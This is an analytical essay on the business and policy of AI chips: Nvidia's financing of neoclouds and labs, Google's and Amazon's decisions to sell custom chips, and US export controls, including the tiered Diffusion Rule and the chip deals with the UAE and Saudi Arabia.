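Patel suggested a rival explanation to Huang: that Nvidia steers scarce chips to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda so that it won't depend on a handful of hyperscalers, some of which make competing chips. Nvidia has a motive to do this, since Patel put the five largest hyperscalers' share of its revenue at 60% at the time. Huang rejected the premise, but he also said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nebius and Nscale would not be where they are. When asked how both could be true, he said that neoclouds come to Nvidia with a business plan and some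 expertise, and that if they need investment to get started, Nvidia provides it.

The sales figures fit the favouritism theory, but they fit a neutral queue almost as well. Sales outside the hyperscalers nearly tripled in a year, but that category includes governments and ordinary companies, and hyperscalers with their own chips may have chosen to order fewer GPUs than they otherwise would. In the October quarter, sales to hyperscalers rose by 23% and sales to everyone else by 19%. If Nvidia were steadily shifting supply away from hyperscalers, sales to everyone else would have grown faster, though one quarter is limited evidence.

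CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first five clouds to receive Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They are much smaller than the other three, so their early access looks like a favour, but Huang's rule would also have put them near the front if they had suitable data centres ready. On price, Nvidia appears to favour the hyperscalers instead, by giving them a discount.

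The financial help is much easier to document. A neocloud can't enter Huang's queue without a purchase order, and it can't place a large order without borrowing. When Nvidia invests in a neocloud or guarantees some of its obligations, banks become willing to lend, and the neocloud can pay for a site, power and chips. It then qualifies for the queue under the same rule as everyone else. So Huang may be right about the order in which Nvidia ships chips, and Patel may also be right that Nvidia props up neoclouds.

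Selling to neoclouds reduces Nvidia's dependence on a few large customers less than the sales figures suggest. Huang said that most of the Nvidia chips at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle serve outside customers. The frontier labs are among the largest of these, and they also rent from neoclouds. Kress expects the labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, regardless of whose data centers they use. Smaller AI companies also depend heavily on investors. Kress said venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, about 70% of which goes on compute. Selling to neoclouds therefore makes Nvidia less dependent on hyperscalers' budgets but more dependent on investors continuing to fund AI companies.

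### Why Nvidia invests in its customers

Nvidia lost much of Anthropic's business to rivals that invested first. Huang told Patel that Google and Amazon put large sums into Anthropic, which used their chips in return. He said that Nvidia was in no position to invest billions at the time, and that he had assumed labs could raise what they needed from venture capitalists. He said he would not make the same mistake again.

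Nvidia has put about $30 billion into OpenAI and up to $10 billion into Anthropic. In the first nine months of its 2026–27 fiscal year, it spent $58.1 billion on shares in AI companies, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). That is less than its net income for the October quarter. Huang said that when Nvidia invests in one developer it tries to invest in all of them, because nobody can tell in advance who will win. As thezvi points out, Nvidia still chooses how much each one gets and at what valuation.

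Nvidia helps neoclouds financially. It has chosen not to run a large cloud of its own, so it has an interest in others running them. According to Patel, it invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and agreed to pay for up to $6.3 billion of capacity if CoreWeave can't find other customers. Nvidia also rents computing capacity for its own use. In October 2025 it had $26 billion of multi-year agreements with cloud companies, up from $12.6 billion.

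Kress described a newer arrangement in August 2026. Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum portion of a data centre's capacity, which reassures the banks, and in exchange takes a share of any rent above that minimum. Suppose a data centre could earn $1 billion a year in rent, and Nvidia guarantees $600 million and takes a quarter of anything above that. If the neocloud rents out everything, Nvidia receives $100 million a year on top of what it earned from selling the chips, which is what Kress meant by "we get paid twice". If rents come to only $400 million, Nvidia pays the missing $200 million.

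### Following the money through one deal

A deal that Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic announced in November 2025 shows how an investment can return to the investor as revenue. *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts trillions in AI infrastructure spending* (Goldman, 2025) gives the terms.

1. Nvidia invests up to $10 billion in Anthropic and receives shares. Microsoft invests up to $5 billion.
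2. Anthropic commits to buying $30 billion of compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.
3. Microsoft buys Nvidia systems to supply that compute.
4. Nvidia records the sale as revenue.

Nvidia's portion of the $30 billion depends on how much Microsoft spends on buildings, power and other equipment, and how much it keeps as profit. If half of the $30 billion pays for Nvidia products, Nvidia gets $15 billion in revenue and, at a 75% margin, about $11 billion in gross profit. That profit would cover Nvidia's investment, and Nvidia would still own the shares.

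The investment may not account for all of that profit, because Anthropic might have rented some of the same chips anyway. But Anthropic had good alternatives in TPUs and Trainium, so the deal probably won Nvidia some business. The deal also can't have been entirely circular, because even if Anthropic spent all of the two companies' money on Azure, that would cover only half of the $30 billion. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

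### The guarantee behind OpenAI's Ohio campus

Nvidia's largest commitment to a customer is a guarantee of up to $105 billion, which involves no payment up front. Nvidia announced it in August 2026 for PORTS-Pike, a campus SB Energy is building in Ohio, where OpenAI will lease Nvidia compute. In return, OpenAI promised that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). A seller can ask for this kind of non-cash concession when its chips and its credit are both scarce. The promise keeps AMD's chips and OpenAI's own chips out of a very large site for as long as it lasts.

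Lenders accept a guarantee like this because they think Nvidia is more likely to pay than a loss-making lab. Kress said in November that it takes effect only once the financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way, so the $105 billion is a maximum that Nvidia might reach later. Nvidia's guarantees for all customers now total $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). That is a little more than five months of its net income at the current rate.

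In July, before the deal was final, reports that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for the campus worried investors. By Birmingham's figures, the annual cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's bonds rose from $40,000 to $82,000, and the company's market value fell by $250 billion. The smaller final guarantee didn't reassure investors much, because they took it as a sign of weaker demand.

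### Is this circular financing?

Critics call these arrangements circular financing, meaning that Nvidia funds purchases of its own products. They argue that its revenue then overstates what customers would buy with their own money. They also argue that if AI spending falls, Nvidia would lose both orders and money on its shareholdings and guarantees. Osmonbekov quotes an analyst who calls Nvidia "double exposed" for this reason.

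Kress replied in August that the labs have real customers, that usage is "skyrocketing", and that only a lack of compute limits their growth. She said that independent lenders judge each deal on its merits and that Nvidia isn't making loans. She added that if one customer drops out, others can use the same equipment.

Nvidia's investments are too small to account for most of its recent revenue, which weakens the charge that it is buying its own sales. Even if all $58.1 billion it invested over nine months had come back as orders in the July and October quarters, more than 70% of its $212 billion revenue in those quarters would have come from elsewhere. Guarantees could have a larger effect, because each one allows a customer to borrow from others. Nvidia is also working with Apollo, BlackRock, KKR and other firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure.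 Those investors are risking their own capital, though, so they have reason to check whether anyone will use what they build.

"We're not making loans" is accurate, but if OpenAI can't pay and Nvidia has to cover its obligations, Nvidia still loses money much as a lender would. Kress's point about reusing the equipment is a better response to concerns about risk, at least while chips are scarce. If OpenAI abandoned part of the Ohio campus now, Anthropic or Microsoft would probably want to take it over.

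That would not help in a general slump. Rents would fall everywhere, Nvidia would have to pay on several guarantees at once, and it would still owe its suppliers for components. The $390 billion in supply commitments would then matter more than the $118 billion in guarantees. Kress said in November that Nvidia would remain selective about further guarantees.

US securities regulators have also opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). The inquiry is at an early stage, its focus is unclear, and no public report has connected it to customer financing.

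## Should a company that designs AI chips sell them or keep them?

A company that designs AI chips usually does better by selling some of them, unless the buyer competes closely with the company's services and has no other good source of chips. Nvidia sells to almost everyone and has declined to become a hyperscaler. Google long kept its TPUs for its own services and its cloud customers, but now also supplies them to other companies' data centres. Amazon still offers Trainium only through its cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), but plans to start selling the chips in late 2027.

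### Why Nvidia doesn't run a large cloud

Huang told Patel that Nvidia tries to do "as much as needed, as little as possible". He thinks nobody else would have built CUDA or the fast links between Nvidia's chips, but plenty of companies will run clouds even if Nvidia doesn't. Helping a neocloud such as CoreWeave also costs Nvidia far less than running a large cloud itself.

Nvidia also has commercial reasons not to run a large cloud business. Such a business would compete with the hyperscalers, Nvidia's main customers, and give them a stronger reason to replace Nvidia's chips with their own. Smaller cloud companies would have to worry that Nvidia might supply its own data centres first in a shortage.

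Renting out compute also earns less profit per dollar of sales than selling chips. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). That is a margin of 36%, compared with Nvidia's 67%, though the comparison is loose because Google Cloud sells much besides AI compute. A cloud business also needs far more capital. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital investments that quarter, and its free cash flow was negative.

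### How Google and Amazon came to sell their chips

Google began using TPUs in 2015, and for years outsiders could use them only by renting them in Google's cloud, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google had almost 4 million H100-equivalents of TPUs at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of its compute, while the other hyperscalers relied mainly on Nvidia.

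Google then gradually allowed its TPUs to run outside its own data centers. Neoclouds such as Fluidstack began running them, and Meta installed them in its own data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Google still kept most of its TPUs in July 2026, as Ghoshal reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026).

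By October, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, counted more than 100 significant TPU customers. Oracle will be the first major rival cloud to offer Google's newest TPUs, starting in 2027. OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs and has advertised for an engineer to lead work on adapting its frontier models to them. According to *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers* (Rijo, 2026), Google has also designed a version for outside customers, the TPU 8tx, which isolates data in use and is meant for regulated firms.

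Production has risen quickly to match. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second, with computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s. Some of these went to Anthropic, so the increase reflects growth in TPU compute everywhere, not just at Google.

Amazon has moved more slowly. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, first suggested selling Trainium to outside data centres in mid-2026, as Chen reported in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026). The $25 billion in that title is an annual rate for all of Amazon's chips, including ordinary server processors. Jassy has since confirmed the plan to sell Trainium. Amazon's engineers are now testing it in data centres that AWS did not build and with different networking equipment, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to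 customers* (2026).

Amazon reported in its first-quarter results that Anthropic would take up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on its Trainium chips and OpenAI about 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Selling the chips outright, instead of only renting out capacity, would extend a business that already serves the biggest labs, at a time when Amazon has trouble getting enough chips made. Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's chips and AI models, expects supply from TSMC to be the main difficulty.

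### What a company gains by keeping its chips

Vertical integration means one company carries out successive stages of production, such as designing chips and running the data centres that use them. It saves the margin that a separate supplier would charge. SemiAnalysis recently estimated the price of a Trainium3 chip at $20,000 to $25,000 and that of a comparable Nvidia GB200 at about $53,000. This suggests that custom chips save more than Huang claims, at least for Amazon, since a discount of more than half would pay for a lot of software work.

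It is harder to establish whether the chips are comparable, because most of the claims come from sellers. Huang complained to Patel in April that neither Google nor Amazon would enter its chips in InferenceMAX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, says the TPU 8i performs about as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin, or better, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

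An integrated company can also refuse to supply its rivals, or supply them late or at a high price. Economists call this foreclosure. It is profitable when the company's own service gains more from weaker competition than the company loses in chip sales. A company can also foreclose rival chip sellers by getting customers to use only its chips. OpenAI's promise to use only Nvidia equipment at its Ohio campus shuts out AMD, and Google shuts out Nvidia whenever it fills one of its own data centres with TPUs.

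A company that keeps its chips gives up sales revenue and the chance to spread design costs over more units. Google now has little to gain from spreading those costs further. If a TPU generation cost $2 billion to design, the design cost would be $2,500 per chip over a quarter's output of 800,000 chips, and about $600 per chip over a year's output at the same rate. For a designer that needs only 50,000 chips, it would be $40,000 per chip, so sales to outside customers could determine whether the project is worth starting.

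A larger base of software users probably matters more to Google, because it could give TPUs some of the lock-in that Nvidia gets from CUDA.

### When does refusing a rival pay?

Suppose a chip designer that also runs an AI service can make a chip for $10,000 and sell it for $25,000, a profit of $15,000. Over the chip's life, the buyer could use it to sell $60,000 of AI services, and the designer would make $30,000 in profit if it won all of those sales instead. Whether the designer gains by selling the chip depends on two fractions: *d*, the share of the buyer's sales that would otherwise go to the designer, and *u*, the share of the chip's compute that the buyer could not get from another supplier.

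gain from selling = $15,000 − (*d* × *u* × $30,000)

| Buyer | *d* | *u* | Profit lost on the designer's own service | Gain from selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | 0% | 100% | $0 | $15,000 |
| AI company with mostly different customers | 20% | 100% | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Close rival with no other source | 80% | 100% | $24,000 | −$9,000 |
| Close rival that can replace half the compute | 80% | 50% | $12,000 | $3,000 |

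If a buyer has no other source of chips, refusing to sell to it is profitable only if more than half of the buyer's sales would be taken from the designer. If the buyer can replace half the compute, refusing is never profitable, because even a buyer that took all its sales from the designer would cost the designer only $15,000. Refusing to sell is therefore most tempting when the designer's chips are much better than anyone else's or when all other chips have sold out.

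Even then, the designer may not have to refuse, because it could charge the close rival $34,000 or more and be no worse off than if it had kept the chip off the market. Economists sceptical of foreclosure claims have long argued that a seller with a strong position can collect its profit through the price of the input, so it gains little from shutting out a good customer. The argument works less well here because it is hard to put a price on helping a rival build a better model next year. The rival may also refuse to pay that much if Nvidia charges less.

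The table assumes that the designer can get another chip made for every one it sells. When TSMC and the memory makers have no capacity left, each chip sold leaves one fewer for the designer's own service. If that service would have earned $20,000 from the chip after paying to make it, even the sale to the drug company leaves the designer $5,000 worse off than keeping the chip. The price would have to exceed $30,000 for selling to be more profitable.

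But a chip earns nothing until it is installed in a building with electricity. A designer short of either can sell chips it couldn't use yet, and the buyer's lenders pay for the rest of the data centre. This probably explains part of Google's change of policy, given how much it already spends. According to Epoch AI, lenders put up roughly $35 billion for the chips in more than a gigawatt of TPU systems leased by Anthropic, and the five Fluidstack data centres that will hold them are financed separately.

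### Why would Google supply Anthropic?

Anthropic's Claude models compete directly with Google's Gemini, yet Google's chips account for about half of Anthropic's planned spending on compute. Parekh's breakdown of the company's October 2026 stock-market filing has three parts:

- $161.2 billion for five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom
- $114.5 billion for Google Cloud, an unspecified part of which is for TPUs
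- a further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic estimates it could spend on TPU compute from 2028 to 2031

The total is at least $400 billion, though the last part is an estimate and not a commitment.

In October 2025, Google and Anthropic agreed to a deal for up to a million TPUs, with about a gigawatt coming online in 2026. Broadcom will supply roughly another 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. That second agreement alone probably covers more compute than Google's TPU fleet had at the end of 2025.

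Google could not have slowed Anthropic much by refusing to sell it TPUs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, Anthropic trains Claude on Trainium and Nvidia GPUs as well as TPUs. It therefore already has the software to use any of the three. In the example's terms, *d* is fairly high but *u* is well below 100%. A refusal would have sent much of the $400 billion to Amazon and Nvidia. It would still have slowed Anthropic somewhat, because neither company has chips to spare.

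Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it recovers some of what it loses when customers choose Claude over Gemini. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's agreements let it tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity is involved. Neither investor gets much control in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly "strategic business partners" and that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%.

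The strongest argument against the deal for Google is that Anthropic can use the chips to develop models that compete with Gemini. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development. Google gets paid for the chips now, but the damage to Gemini may come a year or two later, when Anthropic releases the models it trained on them. Google's researchers also compete with Google Cloud for chips, so every TPU that goes to Anthropic may be one that Google DeepMind wanted.

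Outsiders can't tell whether Google charges Anthropic extra to make up for this, because the prices are blacked out in the published contracts. Anthropic's position is also less secure than its choice of suppliers suggests. It has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and must pay for much of it even if its customers use little (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It can play suppliers off against one another when negotiating a contract, but has much less leverage once it has signed.

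Supplying Meta is easier to justify. Meta competes with Google for advertising and also develops frontier models, but it could buy chips from Nvidia or AMD instead. Broadcom is also increasing production of Meta's own custom chip, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Withholding TPUs would therefore barely slow Meta down, while supplying them earns Google money that would otherwise go mostly to Nvidia and gives it a demanding user outside its own cloud.

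### Do custom chips spread compute more widely?

In April Huang told Patel that the growth of two custom chips, TPUs and Trainium, was "100% Anthropic" and that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend". He was wrong about TPUs even then, since Google takes most of them. His point about outside demand was stronger, but it is weaker now that OpenAI has committed to Trainium and plans to buy TPUs. OpenAI made its TPU plans public only two months after Nvidia guaranteed its Ohio campus.

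Additional chip suppliers add little compute in the short run, because they all compete for the same factories and memory. If Google had never designed a TPU, it would have bought many more Nvidia chips, and Nvidia would have had more manufacturing capacity to make them. But custom chips change who decides where the output goes. Google can secure its own supply without waiting in Nvidia's queue, and it can choose which outsiders get the rest.

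The biggest labs have gained from having TPUs as an alternative, even when they kept buying from Nvidia. SemiAnalysis argues that a company can benefit from TPUs before using any, presumably because Nvidia offers better terms to a buyer that could switch. Consistent with this, OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, a new deal with Nvidia followed, and OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. A start-up whose code runs only on CUDA cannot threaten to switch to get better terms.

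Broadcom has gained at least as much. Its AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion in its third quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. It will design and supply Google's TPUs through 2031, and it also makes OpenAI's first custom chip. Like Nvidia, it finances buyers. Anthropic can defer up to $42 billion of its chip rent by giving Broadcom notes at 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter.

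So far, custom chips have mainly moved power from Nvidia to Google, Amazon and Broadcom, and given a few frontier labs a better bargaining position. This is better than having a single dominant supplier, because a lab that one company turns away can try another. But custom chips haven't spread ownership of compute more widely. Google became the largest owner of AI compute with chips it mostly kept, and the main outside buyers of its TPUs are already among the largest owners or users.

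Smaller companies will benefit more if switching chips becomes easier, and AI may help. Amazon's tools can now convert code written in PyTorch, a common framework for AI models, into instructions for its Trainium chips, though the result may run less efficiently than hand-tuned code. Reactor, a start-up, got a model running on Trainium within a couple of months with help from AI coding agents and a few Amazon employees, but it still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

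## Which countries may buy American AI chips, and on what terms?

Buyers in most countries can import American AI chips without a licence, as long as their parent company isn't based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. China faces the tightest limits, and the Gulf states get chips through agreements that control who may receive them. In January 2025 the US adopted a much stricter system that would have capped imports into most of the world, but a new administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply.

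### How Washington sorts buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence based on the product, destination, buyer and intended use. BIS also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, so its rules apply to Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It widened this power in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

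US rules require a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any destination, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces this only for some countries. As of July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these are countries that raise national-security concerns, countries that raise missile concerns, and countries under a US arms embargo, with exceptions for close partners. China is in all three groups. Saudi Arabia is in the missile group, so its buyers need a licence too.

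A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery in another country. Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS normally refuses these applications, though since 2025 Washington has made exceptions for two older Nvidia chips, the H20 and H200.

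### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only if a chip exceeded two limits at once. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, and its processing score had to be at least 4,800. BIS now calls this score total processing performance:

processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

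The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's older A100 scores 4,992.

Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips. The A800 and H800, its Chinese-market versions of the two chips, calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. That slows large training runs, but skilled engineers can recover much of the loss by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

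In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also began to consider performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a designer could have split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit. The limit was lower for denser chips. At a density of about 2.9 it was 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 to score 2,368.

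| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Covered in October 2022? | Covered in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

The H20's rated arithmetic speed is only 15% of the H100's, but it reads its memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, that would raise the cap on a single user's output from 48 tokens per second to about 57. BIS's rules restricted arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, and left Nvidia free to sell a chip that was very good at inference. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, about a year and a half after Nvidia announced it.

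Nvidia broke no rule by adjusting its chips for China to stay within the export limit, and AMD did the same. When the limit is a number, designers know exactly what they may sell, and a company with large sales at stake will build right up to it. BIS could leave a margin by setting the limit far lower, but it would then also restrict chips that pose little risk.

### Rationing most of the world

US officials also worried that Chinese users were getting compute through other countries, by renting it or by setting up shell companies. In 2023 they extended the licence requirement to several more countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. G42, the UAE's main AI company, got Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). In return it sold its stakes in Chinese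 firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. The Biden administration liked the result but thought negotiating each deal separately was too slow to repeat everywhere.

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before leaving office. The rule divided the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
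|---|---|---|
| One | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Two | Most of the world, including India, Switzerland and the UAE | Capped for each country |
| Three | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Almost none |

Each tier-two country could import chips with a combined processing score of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts to roughly 50,000 H100s. A country that reached an agreement with Washington could import twice as much. Because newer chips have higher scores, the base cap would have covered only about 20,000 Blackwells. H20s and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count toward the cap.

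Trusted companies could go well beyond the cap. A tier-two company such as G42 could apply for its own, much higher limit if it accepted security checks and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights. American hyperscalers could get blanket permission to build data centers in most countries if they kept at least half of their compute in the US, no more than a quarter outside tier one, and no more than 7% in any single tier-two country.

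These percentages favoured American owners. A hyperscaler with 2 million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in one tier-two country, nearly three times what that country's own firms could normally import. This was largely intended, because the administration wanted American cloud companies to act as gatekeepers. Friendly countries would be able to use AI, while the largest data centres and the ability to train the strongest models would stay in the US and a few allied countries.

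### Objections from sellers and allies

Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". Fortune (2025) reported that Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president of government affairs, called it "misguided" and "sweeping overreach". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that buyers facing caps and paperwork would turn to Huawei, and that China would take over most of the world's AI market.

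Biden officials replied that Huawei had few chips to spare. Carnegie reported that Huawei didn't appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its advanced AI chips, and that China was still smuggling in foreign ones for its own use. Events since then mostly support the officials on this point. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and China could use all of it. The companies' argument would be stronger if Chinese output grew enough to leave a surplus.

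Allies objected to the ranking itself. Tier two contained more than half of NATO's members, along with Israel and Mexico. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence think tank, points out that the ranking put Singapore, a trusted US partner, in the same tier as Yemen. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a new two-tier world order and predicts that the rule might have the opposite of its intended effect.

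The cap would have had little practical effect on most countries, because few could build a data centre large enough to reach it. But many more felt insulted by it, which gave governments that had never thought about their chip supply a reason to consider it.

### From rationing to promotion

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It never completed the repeal, and GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect. BIS submitted a new rule for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the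 administration no longer planned a replacement.

The current freedom to buy therefore depends mostly on the US government's decision not to enforce a rule that still exists. A later administration could probably reverse that decision faster than it could write a new rule, which is a risk for anyone planning a data centre that will need chips for years.

In July 2025 President Trump created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The government helps selected groups with financing and diplomacy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists the program's aims as stronger ties with allies, wider use of American standards and less reliance on "adversarial nations". Packages must still comply with export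 controls.

Selling the whole package could extend lock-in well beyond CUDA. A ministry that runs American applications on American models in an American-designed data centre would have to replace all three to switch suppliers. Biden's officials also wanted dependence on American technology to give Washington influence, but they expected to gain that influence by limiting access and attaching conditions. The Trump administration expects to gain more by selling widely. But the largest deals it has approved came from bargaining with individual governments, the method the Biden administration had found too slow.

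### What the Gulf was promised, and what has arrived

During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It will include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American partners. Press reports at the time described a plan to supply up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Saudi Arabia's government-backed AI company, Humain, later said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how much Washington then approved.

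| Buyer | Plan | US approval | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, UAE | 1-gigawatt cluster within a 5-gigawatt campus | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 | Two buildings complete, with 200 megawatts |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips; a 500-megawatt site with xAI | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | About 27,000 GPUs due in phases, starting this quarter |

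The first approvals were close to what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. The GB300 is a Blackwell product, so 35,000 of them equal roughly 88,000 H100-equivalents, just below the 100,000 available to a tier-two country with a government agreement. (Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs, which would double the figure.) At the same rating, the 600,000 chips in Humain's full plan would provide 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than all Chinese companies combined officially owned at the end of 2025.

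It is easier to confirm that a data centre has been built than to confirm how many chips it contains. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the completion of the two Abu Dhabi buildings on 8 December. Humain's plan for 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts implies about 3,100 watts per GPU, so 200 megawatts could support about 64,000. Neither G42 nor the US government has said how many are installed. Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), but its expansion includes an American data centre, so some of the chips may be there.

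Qatar may be next. It can import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028, with 100,000 for its national AI company, Qai, and 200,000 for data centres run by American companies, according to *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by the software firm iFynx. The US government hasn't published all the terms.

### The conditions on the UAE's chips

In July 2026 the US gave the UAE a new status that lets named buyers import advanced chips without a licence. They are the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The company that receives the chips and every end user must be on the list. State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify automatically. Anyone else in the UAE still needs a licence but can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide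 on an application.

G42 and Core42 have this freedom only until 6 April 2027, unless BIS extends it. Under the rule, BIS expects them to become US companies by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "become US companies". The American companies' approval has no such deadline, so Washington keeps most of its leverage over the local owners.

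A place on the list doesn't override the rules on forbidden uses and users, and an exporter still breaks the law if it ships chips knowing they will be diverted. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, some UAE companies developed systems for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion under earlier approvals. The firm expects the US to look for similar measures elsewhere and to use the UAE rule as a template for other partners.

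### What each side got

The UAE gets chips years before it could hope to make its own, and it may also gain a new industry. G42's chief executive wants to export AI services from the Abu Dhabi campus, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The July rule also gives the UAE government easier access to American military goods, satellites and energy equipment.

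American companies get customers, cheap sites for their data centres and a large role in running them. Washington has drawn G42 away from Chinese suppliers, but much of what the US received has little to do with AI. BIS justified the July rule by citing the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, part of the conflict with Iran, and Emirati investment in the US worth more than $1 trillion. Chips have become part of a much larger deal, so a dispute over something else could delay a shipment.

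The bargain may also involve private interests. BIS said it would "favorably review" licences for MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, without giving a specific reason. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. This does not prove that the investment influenced the rule, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when the government approves named companies one at a time.

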